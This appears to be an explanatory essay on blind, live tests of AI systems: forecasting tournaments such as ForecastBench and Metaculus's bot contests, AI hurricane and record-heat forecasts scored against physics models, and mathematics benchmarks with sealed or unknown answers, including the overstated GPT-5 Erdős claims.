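In a live forecasting tournament, the organisers publish questions about events that have not happened yet, each with a deadline. They record the forecasts as they arrive and score them after the event. No model can have seen the outcome in training or find it online, because the event happens after the deadline. Forecasters can therefore search the web freely without the temporal leakage that undermines backtests.

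Organisers often score yes/no questions with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), where lower is better. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that a company will file for a stock market listing by March. If she says 80%, she scores 0.04 if it files and 0.64 if it does not, so her expected score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she exaggerates and says 100%, she scores 0 or 1, and her expected score rises to 0.20. A forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes.

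### ForecastBench

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting predictions from political and economic experts and reported in 2005 that they did barely better than chance. He later described a small group who forecast unusually well, whom he called superforecasters. Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026) recounts this history. Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI systems with superforecasters.

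Each round has 500 questions. Half are market questions, taken from forecasting and betting sites such as Metaculus, Manifold and Polymarket. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, by filling in templates with data from databases. A typical one is whether a company's share price will be higher on a certain date than it is today.

The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. AI systems have answered different questions since then, so ForecastBench adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, works through the adjustment for market questions. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that now have answers, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, while the market prices on the day the forecasts were due scored 0.1003. The superforecasters therefore beat the market by 0.0173. ForecastBench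 subtracts this margin from the market's average score across the whole pool of questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026, and gets 0.0596. It then converts the result to an index:

index = 100 × (1 − √adjusted Brier score)

The superforecasters' index on market questions is therefore 75.6. Without adjustment, a perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who always predicted 50% would score 50.

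The index is suitable for comparing forecasters on the same day, but not for tracking one forecaster over time. The superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions in April 2026. Their score had fallen by almost five points by August, even though their forecasts had not changed, because the pool had filled with questions that were harder for the market to predict.

AI systems caught up with superforecasters during 2026. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8. AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and at the end of June a system from Cassi AI became the first to pass them on market questions.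 By September, Harford reports, superforecasters had an overall index of 68.9 and the best AI system had 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored just over 61.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes the result as parity rather than a win for AI. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, there would be about a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one the institute reported in July. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though the evidence for a gap was somewhat stronger (*p* = 0.14 to 0.16).

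Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to the comparison in *Not So Fast* because the superforecasters answered once, two years ago, working largely alone and with little chance to update. They normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts, and research suggests that teams do better than individuals. The objection is fair, although ForecastBench uses the median of the superforecasters' answers, which should recover some of the benefit of a group. The institute warns that its adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

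### Metaculus's bot tournaments

Metaculus avoids this problem by having people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Its bot tournament, FutureEval, runs every four months. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus had ten professional forecasters answer 99 of the same questions and hid their forecasts from the bots.

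Metaculus then compares two teams, the ten professionals and the ten best bots. It picks the bots by their results on the questions the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get onto the team by being lucky on questions both groups answered. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

The head-to-head score for a yes/no question compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave the outcome 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the bots score about −20. The table gives the bot team's average score per question. The summer figure and the earlier series come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

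| Season | Bot team against professionals | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' lead shrank from 20 points to almost nothing in about a year. In spring 2026 the professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individual professionals have kept more of an advantage. In the spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in the summer professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

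Better language models probably explain only part of the bots' improvement. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which give various models a news summary and nearly the same prompt each season. One of these came first in early 2025 and another came second that spring. In spring 2026 none reached the top ten, even though they ran on much newer models. The leading bots used more elaborate methods. The winner's developer told Metaculus that the bot runs several kinds of search in parallel, looks up the web pages that will settle each question, and combines the results of repeated runs. But combining forecasts helps only if the forecasters are good. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

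Metaculus also runs the Metaculus Cup, its most popular contest for people. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes (Metaculus, 2026). In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI system came third (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). On 20 August, during the summer contest, a bot called laertes was in the lead and AI systems held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). When the contest ended in September, AI systems had taken the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). It was the first time an AI had won, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

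### Copying the crowd

A forecaster can do well in a live tournament just by repeating what other people think. ForecastBench makes this easy because each market question comes with the market price from ten days before the deadline. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The superforecasters also saw prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

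Dominus calculates that a system that copied the market price it was given would have scored 70.9 on market questions in August 2026. Three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, so both appear to have improved on the price.

A stricter test covered 527 sets of forecasts, each with at least 50 settled market questions. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Tested alone, each beat the price, with *p*-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus argues that testing these two alone is fair because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom ForecastBench chose as its benchmark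 in 2024, but less so for Cassi, which drew attention because it already led the same leaderboard, on many of the same questions.

The price forecasters receive is also slightly out of date by the deadline, so this test is a little harsh. A system that copied that price exactly would score worse than the newer price.

Models that cannot search forecast much better when they are given the market price. ForecastBench runs its own basic models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Their median index was 51.5 without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it, still below the score for copying the price unchanged.

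Paleka and colleagues recommended in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that tests measure a system's edge over the crowd. ForecastBench's adjustment for market questions does this, but a reader who sees only the index can't tell that most of the score comes from information supplied with the question.

Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts, but a bot with a search engine and a professional may both still find betting odds on the same event. If both teams rely on the same odds, their scores will be close for that reason. Something similar may have happened in a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to Good Judgment, the system's explanations described a heavy reliance on market-based trackers. The test was also a backtest, which makes it weaker evidence.

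Betting real money is a better check on whether an AI is copying the market price, because a bettor who agrees with the price can't expect to profit from a bet. A start-up founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Luck is an unlikely explanation if the AI made many separate bets, but founders whose AIs lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

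### Confident bets on one big event

Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting honest probabilities, but Paleka and colleagues show that this can conflict with trying to finish first in a contest. Suppose a hidden coin toss affects every question. Each event has a two-thirds chance of happening if the coin lands heads and a one-third chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster who doesn't know how the coin landed says 50% every time and can expect a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A gambler who assumes heads says 67% every time and can expect 0.22 if the coin landed heads and 0.33 if it landed tails, or 0.28 on average.

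When many questions in a forecasting contest depend on one coin toss, a gambler who answers as if the coin will land heads is a worse forecaster than someone who honestly reports the uncertainty, but will usually beat the honest forecaster if it does land heads. If a second gambler assumes tails, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win a long contest, and the honest forecaster will come second. The logarithmic score used by Paleka and colleagues gives the same pattern. In real contests, a presidential election can have the same effect as the coin toss because it affects questions about tariffs, student loans and many other subjects. The winner of a forecasting contest about 2022 admitted to choosing answers that would maximise the chance of winning.

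Paleka and colleagues leave open whether AI forecasters bet like this, but the same result can arise without anyone intending it. If hundreds of bots enter with different biases, the one whose bias happens to match that season's outcomes will tend to finish first. The Metaculus Cup is especially vulnerable because it has only about fifty questions, and Alexander thinks luck plays a large part in it. Metaculus's method of choosing the bot team only partly protects against this, because both sets of questions come from the same few months, and a bot that guessed right about one big event would benefit on both.

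Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single success. Bots entered under Cassi's name came sixth in the spring bot tournament and were fourth in the Cup on 20 August, and Cassi's system led ForecastBench in July. A bot from another company, Mantic, came fourth in the spring tournament and was fifth in the Cup on the same date. A reckless bettor would need a lot of luck to place this high repeatedly, though the contests overlapped in time and may have depended on some of the same events.

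### Which questions count, and for how much

ForecastBench's questions overrepresent a few kinds of events. In an early breakdown of 6,402 questions that Paleka and colleagues reproduce, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protest. All of these used one of two templates, both about whether a type of event would become more common in a given country. Market questions make up half of each round, so ACLED has less weight in the scores than in this breakdown. But the market questions are skewed too, since about half of those from Polymarket were about sport.

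The Forecasting Research Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like judgment because they often concern unusual, one-off events. Good Judgment replies that some market questions closely resemble dataset questions. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely work out from climate data. Companies and governments more often want forecasts about new risks for which there is little data.

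Many questions are also nearly settled when forecasters see them. Dominus found that about half of the market questions were priced within 5 percentage points of 0% or 100%. Skill adds almost nothing to a forecaster's score on these questions, so the average score depends mostly on the others.

Even a sensible mix of questions can reward one skill much more than another. If an event has a known probability *b*, a forecaster who always says *b* has an expected Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), where lower is better. That is 0.25 for a coin toss but only 0.0475 for an event with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions of each kind. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% for every coin toss, and averages about 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but improves on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster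 ranks higher, although someone worried about pandemics or financial crises should prefer the first.

Scoring each type of question separately would help, but it requires more questions than most tournaments have. In spring 2026 the Metaculus bot team did better than the professionals on questions with numerical answers (+3.5) and worse on multiple-choice questions (−5.0). There were only 21 numerical questions and 9 multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus advises against reading much into the difference.

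### How many questions it takes

Two forecasters' scores on the same question can differ a lot by chance. Suppose a tester wants to detect a difference of 0.01 in average Brier score, which is half the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025. Suppose also that the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. With *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.15 ÷ √*n*. For an observed difference of 0.01 to be significant at the usual 5% level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors, so

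*n* = (1.96 × 0.15 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 860

Even then, a tester would detect a true difference of 0.01 only about half the time, since the observed difference would fall below 0.01 as often as above it. Detecting it 80% of the time would require about 1,770 questions.

Forecasting questions are rarely independent. Ten questions about the same war may all depend on whether a ceasefire holds. If questions come in groups of ten, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.3, the tester has to multiply the number of questions by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, or 3.7, which raises the 860 questions to about 3,200. If all the questions in each group depended entirely on one outcome, ten questions would provide no more evidence than one.

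The tournaments are much smaller than this. The superforecasters' score on market questions is based on 57 questions, all asked on one day a few months before a US presidential election. Their margin over the market was 0.0173, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354, which does not account for causes shared between question outcomes. ForecastBench gives these 57 questions the same weight in the overall score as the superforecasters' 521 dataset questions.

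Metaculus's confidence interval for spring 2026 ran from −4.87 to 2.37. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, it would take about 800 independent questions, eight times as many as they answered, to make it statistically significant. The summer result is closer to zero but less precise. Its *p*-value of 0.935 implies a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the bots could have been modestly better or modestly worse than the professionals. The change from spring 2025 to spring 2026 is much too large to be noise of this kind, since the spring 2025 interval, −28.63 to −11.41, is well below the one for spring 2026.

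### New events of familiar kinds

The best systems did not retrieve the outcomes, and their results on several sets of questions are hard to attribute to luck. They can make sound judgments about new events, usually with the help of live search. Most of these are familiar kinds of events, such as company results, elections and conflicts, and they are usually settled within months. A forecaster can do well on such questions by checking how often similar events have happened and what has changed recently. Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Relying on similarity to past events is legitimate, and human forecasters do it too, but it may be less useful for events without good precedents.

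*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) discusses conditional forecasts, for which there is less evidence. A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if something else happens first, such as the chance of a stock market crash if a certain party wins an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that AI systems have probably improved since then but are still behind the best superforecasters.

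Policymakers usually need a *causal* forecast, which is harder still. If a weak economy makes voters switch parties, the economy may do badly after the election even if the new government does nothing to harm it. An accurate conditional forecast would then make the new government look responsible for the weak economy. Nobody can rerun an election to see what would have happened otherwise, so the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to get a correct answer to compare with the forecast.

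Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. Some experts doubt that forecasters are especially bad at predicting AI progress. The missed forecasts all depend on one underlying trend, so even a long list of them is closer to a few independent failures than to hundreds.

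## Hurricane and extreme-weather forecasts

Weather services issue new forecasts several times a day and soon learn whether they were right, so they test far more predictions than forecasting tournaments, which settle a few hundred questions a season. AI models now make forecasts that are checked in the same way, and the best of them often predicts a hurricane's path more accurately than the official human forecasters.

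### Learning from reconstructed weather

A conventional weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses physics equations for moving air, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. An AI weather model usually starts from the same kind of estimate, but instead of giving it the equations, developers train a neural network on a *reanalysis*, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics model. The most common reanalysis is ERA5, and developers typically train on its data from 1979 to the mid-2010s. The network learns to predict the atmosphere a short time ahead, often six hours. With six-hour steps, it makes a five-day forecast in 20 steps, using each output as the next input.

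Google DeepMind published its cyclone model in Nature in August 2026. According to the company's *WeatherNext* (2026), it trained the model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 past storms. The model produces an *ensemble*, a set of forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes. It can make one 15-day forecast in under a minute.

### A blind test every six hours

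Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast for each storm in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Each forecast gives the storm's position and strongest wind at eight points in time, from 12 hours to five days ahead. After the season, the centre compares the forecasts with the "best track", a reconstruction of the storm's actual path and winds.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the scoring rules. A forecast counts if the storm was a tropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the time it was for, so nobody can leave out the bad ones. If something unexpected happens and the centre issues a special update, the original forecast still counts. The centre compares models only on the same cases.

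It also has a baseline for each quantity. For the track, this is CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that knows how past storms moved and how the current one is moving, but nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. A forecast's skill is its percentage improvement on the baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) ÷ baseline error

In 2025, official three-day forecasts for the Atlantic missed the storm's position by 85 nautical miles on average and CLIPER5 missed by 294, so the official forecasts had a skill of 71%.

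No model can retrieve the path of a storm that hasn't happened yet. The scoring is less independent than it could be, because Cangialosi and Martinez also co-wrote DeepMind's *Nature* paper. But the official forecasts that DeepMind's model is compared with come from the National Hurricane Center, whose *Forecast Verification* page offers a public database of errors in individual official forecasts going back to 1970.

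A bigger problem for comparing people with AI is that forecasters began using AI models in their daily work in 2025, so some of the accuracy of the official forecasts may come from DeepMind's model.

### Two seasons of live scores

The table gives average errors for 2025. Track errors have been converted to kilometres, and wind errors are in knots (one knot is 1.85 km/h). The baseline for wind is a statistical model like CLIPER5.

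| Ocean and lead time | Track: baseline | Track: official | Track: DeepMind | Wind: baseline | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 3 days | 544 | 151 | 123 | 31.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 794 | 312 | 321 | 37.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 428 | 97 | 84 | 19.3 | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 748 | 207 | 162 | 24.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

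DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts in three of the four rows, by 14% to 22%, and was slightly worse in the fourth. Its wind speed forecasts were no better than the official ones, and were clearly worse in the eastern Pacific. Each average covers 49 to 104 forecasts, many of them for the same few storms.

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports figures for the 2026 season up to 6 September. DeepMind's model had the lowest track errors of any publicly available model and beat the official track forecasts by as much as 30% at five days. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. The most accurate wind speed forecasts came from HCCA, which combines several models and corrects their known biases. The figures come from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center and another co-author of the Nature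 paper.

No Atlantic hurricane had formed by then, so the September figures don't cover Atlantic storms of that strength. The first, Isaias, came ashore near Destin, Florida, in early October. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. The seasonal averages are better evidence than this single forecast, because journalists are more likely to write about a striking success than an ordinary miss.

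A model that predicts a storm's path well may not predict its strength well. Lowry says the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AI model did about as well as DeepMind's on track in 2025. Its wind speed forecasts were worse than simple climatology. The European Centre has since added a correction that cut the wind error to a third of its previous size in backtests on the 2025 season, but the correction has not yet been shown to work in live forecasts.

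### How the backtests held up

Google DeepMind tested its model on cyclones from 2023 and 2024 and reported that its three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. A rough check against the 2025 results supports this claim well for three-day tracks. In the Atlantic, the model's three-day track error was 123 km, almost the same as the two-day error of 121 km for the European Centre's physics model. In the eastern Pacific, its three-day error was smaller than any physics model's two-day error.

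DeepMind's model did less well in other comparisons. In live five-day forecasts in 2025, its track error was only 3 km smaller than the European physics model's in the Atlantic, and 90 km smaller in the eastern Pacific. Particle.news' *DeepMind AI Cyclone Model Enters National Hurricane Center’s Operational Workflow* reports that in internal tests before the model's release, its five-day tracks were 140 km closer to the truth than the European ensemble's, though the 2025 comparison uses the European Centre's single main forecast instead of its ensemble. For wind speed in the eastern Pacific, one of the specialised physics models beat DeepMind's at three days.

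DeepMind also published a chart of yearly three-day errors from 2023 to 2025, showing about 100 km for track and 11 knots for wind. The live 2025 errors, averaged over both oceans and weighted by the number of forecasts, were 105 km and 13.8 knots. The track errors are close, but the live wind error is about a quarter larger. The difficulty of the season probably explains part of this, since the baseline's three-day wind error in the Atlantic was 65% above its five-year average. But the eastern Pacific storms were easier than usual, and the model's wind error there was still 12.9 knots.

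Comparing these samples shows that the backtest was broadly right about the model's accuracy on tracks and somewhat overstated its accuracy on wind speed. The overstatement can't be measured precisely because the samples cover different storms and possibly different oceans. DeepMind also updates its models, so the 2025 and 2026 scores may come from different versions.

### Training a model without strong storms

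Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025 as a Category 5 storm, the strongest class. According to NOAA, the Hurricane Center's parent agency, DeepMind's model predicted its path better than any other model. Melissa formed after the model was trained, but the training data contained other Category 5 storms, so Melissa was within the range of what the model had seen.

Climate scientists call an event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but so rare that the historical record has no example. Live tests therefore include hardly any gray swans. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones by deleting strong storms from a model's training data.

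The researchers used FourCastNet, an early AI weather model that takes relatively little computing power to train, and ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, so the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all storms of Category 3 and above. To check that any failure was not just due to having less data, they made another training set of the same size by deleting moments at random while keeping all the strong storms. A third set left out strong storms only in the North Atlantic, and a fourth only in the western Pacific. They trained 25 copies of the model, five on each of these four sets and five on the full data.

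They then tested the copies on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5, roughly Category 5. The copies trained on the full data and on the randomly reduced data predicted the strengthening fairly well, though they tended to make the storms too weak. The copies trained without strong tropical storms followed the strengthening for about a day, until the pressure neared 988 hPa, and then predicted almost no further strengthening. When the researchers started these copies from a storm already stronger than any in their training data, the copies predicted that it would weaken.

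Hurricane Lee, in 2023, shows how serious this error could be. Its winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. Two kinds of model had been trained on strong storms, and almost all of the 255 forecasts from each reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the models trained without strong storms stayed above 980 hPa, and nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were wrong.

The same models matched the others on the usual tests of global weather, tropical weather and weaker storms, and were comparable even on the tracks of the Category 5 storms. Sun and colleagues point out that a storm's track depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

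The models trained without one ocean's strong storms did much better. The copies trained without strong western Pacific storms predicted that all the test storms there would strengthen, and matched the fully trained copies on 3 of 13. They had evidently learned something from Atlantic storms that also applied in the western Pacific. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, although all the copies had trained on many of them. These systems draw their energy from a different source than tropical storms do, and their winds and pressure are related differently.

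This pattern suggests that FourCastNet needs training examples of the same mechanism at a similar strength, but not necessarily in the same place. Its forecasts also indicate that it had not fully learned the physics. In real cyclones, above the layer of air near the surface, the pressure difference that pulls air inward nearly balances the forces pushing it outward. FourCastNet's forecasts lacked this balance within about 200 km of the storm's centre, even with the full training data. But Sun and colleagues also cite research in which AI models correctly predicted how the atmosphere responds to small local disturbances unlike anything in their training data, so memorized patterns can't fully explain their success.

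The experiment covers one model and one type of event. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to fail in the same way because they learn in the same way, but call this speculation. The test was also harder than most real gray swans would be. It required extrapolating from storms of Category 2 or weaker to Category 5, while the next record-breaking hurricane may exceed the old record only slightly.

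*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three newer AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two models set up for operational use improved on the European physics ensemble by a larger margin near cyclones than worldwide. These models' training data still included strong storms, so this doesn't conflict with Sun and colleagues' results.

### Record heat, and how to score it

Other researchers have looked for unprecedented events in real weather data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhongwei Zhang and three co-authors compared AI models with the European Centre's main physics forecast on record heat, cold and wind. They concluded that the AI models underestimated both how often records were broken and by how much, especially for heat.

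Critics objected to the scoring. Most of the AI models give a single forecast and were trained to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. A physics simulation instead produces one outcome that could happen. Suppose ten afternoons look the same in advance, and nine reach 35°C while one reaches a record 45°C. A model that always predicts the average, 36°C, has a mean squared error of 9, compared with 90 for a model that always predicts 45°C. But if only the record day is scored, the second model looks perfect and the first misses by 9°C.

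Scoring forecasts only on days when an extreme occurred rewards a forecaster for predicting extremes all the time, because false alarms never count. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared three AI models with the physics model on forecasts from 708 start times, up to two a day, in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on. The physics model tended to do better when they scored only the record-breaking events that occurred, but the AI models generally did better on scores that also counted false alarms.

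The AI models predicted extremes too rarely and lost points mostly for misses, while the physics model predicted them more often and lost points mostly for false alarms. Neither kind of score is neutral, since one of the alternative scores can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as an equally large miss. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied a statistical correction to every model's forecasts and found that AI models were the most informative in most settings, including for record-breaking events. Because the correction uses the outcomes, the result shows how good the forecasts could be after adjustment, not how good they were when issued.

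*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoided the mismatch by comparing ensembles with ensembles. It tested two AI systems, WeatherGen and DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, against the European physics ensemble on heat over land in 2022. It also tested the physics ensemble with a standard statistical correction, which weather services often use. The table shows how much each improved the Brier score for record heat three days ahead, and the share of records that were hotter than every forecast in the ensemble at lead times from 12 hours to five days.

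| Ensemble | Improvement on raw physics | Records above every forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Raw physics | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The AI ensembles were better overall, but the simple correction removed their advantage in the last column. Many of the raw physics model's misses therefore came from forecasts that were too cool or too narrow, a fault that forecasters can detect from past errors.

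The size of the AI advantage also depends on which record of the weather is used to score the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used the European Centre's operational estimate, which contained 795,818 record-breaking cases in 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 were in both. When they scored the forecasts against ERA5, the two AI systems lost most of their lead and did worse than the physics ensemble on some measures. The AI systems led again when scored against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, with WeatherNext 2 ahead by 10% at three days and 19% at three and a half days. The station results are the most convincing because neither AI system trained directly on the station measurements. The study was still a backtest of a single year, and it is sound only if neither system trained on data from 2022.

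### New in time, but inside the range

These studies define a record as the highest temperature for a given place, month and hour of the day during 1979–2017. An April afternoon can break that record and still be cooler than an ordinary July afternoon in the same town. The temperature that broke London's July record in 2022 was unprecedented there but familiar in hotter countries, and Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model can sometimes transfer what it learned elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues therefore say that their results do not rule out problems with extrapolating beyond the training data.

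AI models can forecast poorly even when an event is within the range of their training data, if such events are rare. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall between 2020 and 2024, but did worse on the few storms that turned abruptly.

Average scores can easily hide such failures. Suppose a model's wind forecasts miss by an average of 14 knots for ordinary storms and 50 knots for unprecedented ones, and one forecast in 50 is for an unprecedented storm. Its overall average error would be 14.7 knots, a difference too small to notice from one season to the next. If no unprecedented storm formed, the average would stay at 14 knots. Ten more seasons like 2025 would make DeepMind's lead on ordinary tracks much more certain, but they might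 provide almost no evidence of how well its model would forecast a hurricane stronger than any on record.

Physics models can fail on extremes too, as their record-heat forecasts show, but forecasters have a reason to expect the equations to hold in an unprecedented storm. They have no comparable reason to expect this of Google DeepMind's model, which predicts wind speeds from much coarser data than physics models need. DeepMind says that how the model does this is an open question.

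DeepMind has released the model's code and weights, so outsiders can run it on simulated storms stronger than any in the record. Repeating Sun and colleagues' experiment with it would be harder, because the experiment requires a model that was never trained on strong storms. Sun and colleagues had to train every copy of their model from scratch. Each copy took about a week on four processors, and their model takes much less compute to train than DeepMind's.

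## Mathematics problems with sealed or unknown answers

A mathematics test can be blind only if someone is keeping the answer secret or nobody has found it yet. This is because no later event can be used to check a proof, whereas a hurricane forecast can be compared with the storm's actual path within days.

### Fresh exams

The simplest way to keep answers secret is to write new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, which tested models that are now long out of date. They suspected that the answers to GSM8k, a popular set of school word problems, had leaked into training data, so they commissioned GSM1k, a new set in the same style and at the same difficulty. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models more likely to generate GSM8k's problems tended to drop further,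 which suggests partial memorization, though this likelihood accounted for only about 36% of the variation between models.

LiveCodeBench, also from 2024, recorded the publication date of every programming contest problem it used and found that one DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones from the same site.

Mathematical olympiads set new problems every year, and contestants have to write full proofs. In March 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave leading models the six problems of the US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release. Expert graders gave almost every model less than 5% of the marks, although several of them had done well on contests that ask only for a number. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about a quarter of the marks.

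This gap closed in about sixteen months. In July 2026, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with short answers, up from a best score of about 5% in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score to 98% and describes the test as saturated.

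A perfect olympiad score rules out retrieval if the system finished before any solutions were online. It is weaker evidence that the system didn't rely on similar problems, because decades of olympiad problems and solutions are available for training. FrontierMath's problems are private, but Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof* that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the problems and solutions. Access to only part of the set can't by itself explain a score near 100%, but outsiders have to trust that OpenAI didn't train on that part.

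### The "open" Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems scattered through more than 1,500 papers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the site had 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them open.

That autumn, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney typed one of the open problems into ChatGPT, and Scientific American reports that it referred him to a paper with the solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more. Sellke's announcement accurately described the ten problems as "listed as open". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found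 solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems that had all been "open for decades".

Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution. GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Weil deleted his post. Sawhney and Sellke's account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* lists ten problems with previously published solutions, ten more with partial progress in the literature, and another with a misprint in its statement.

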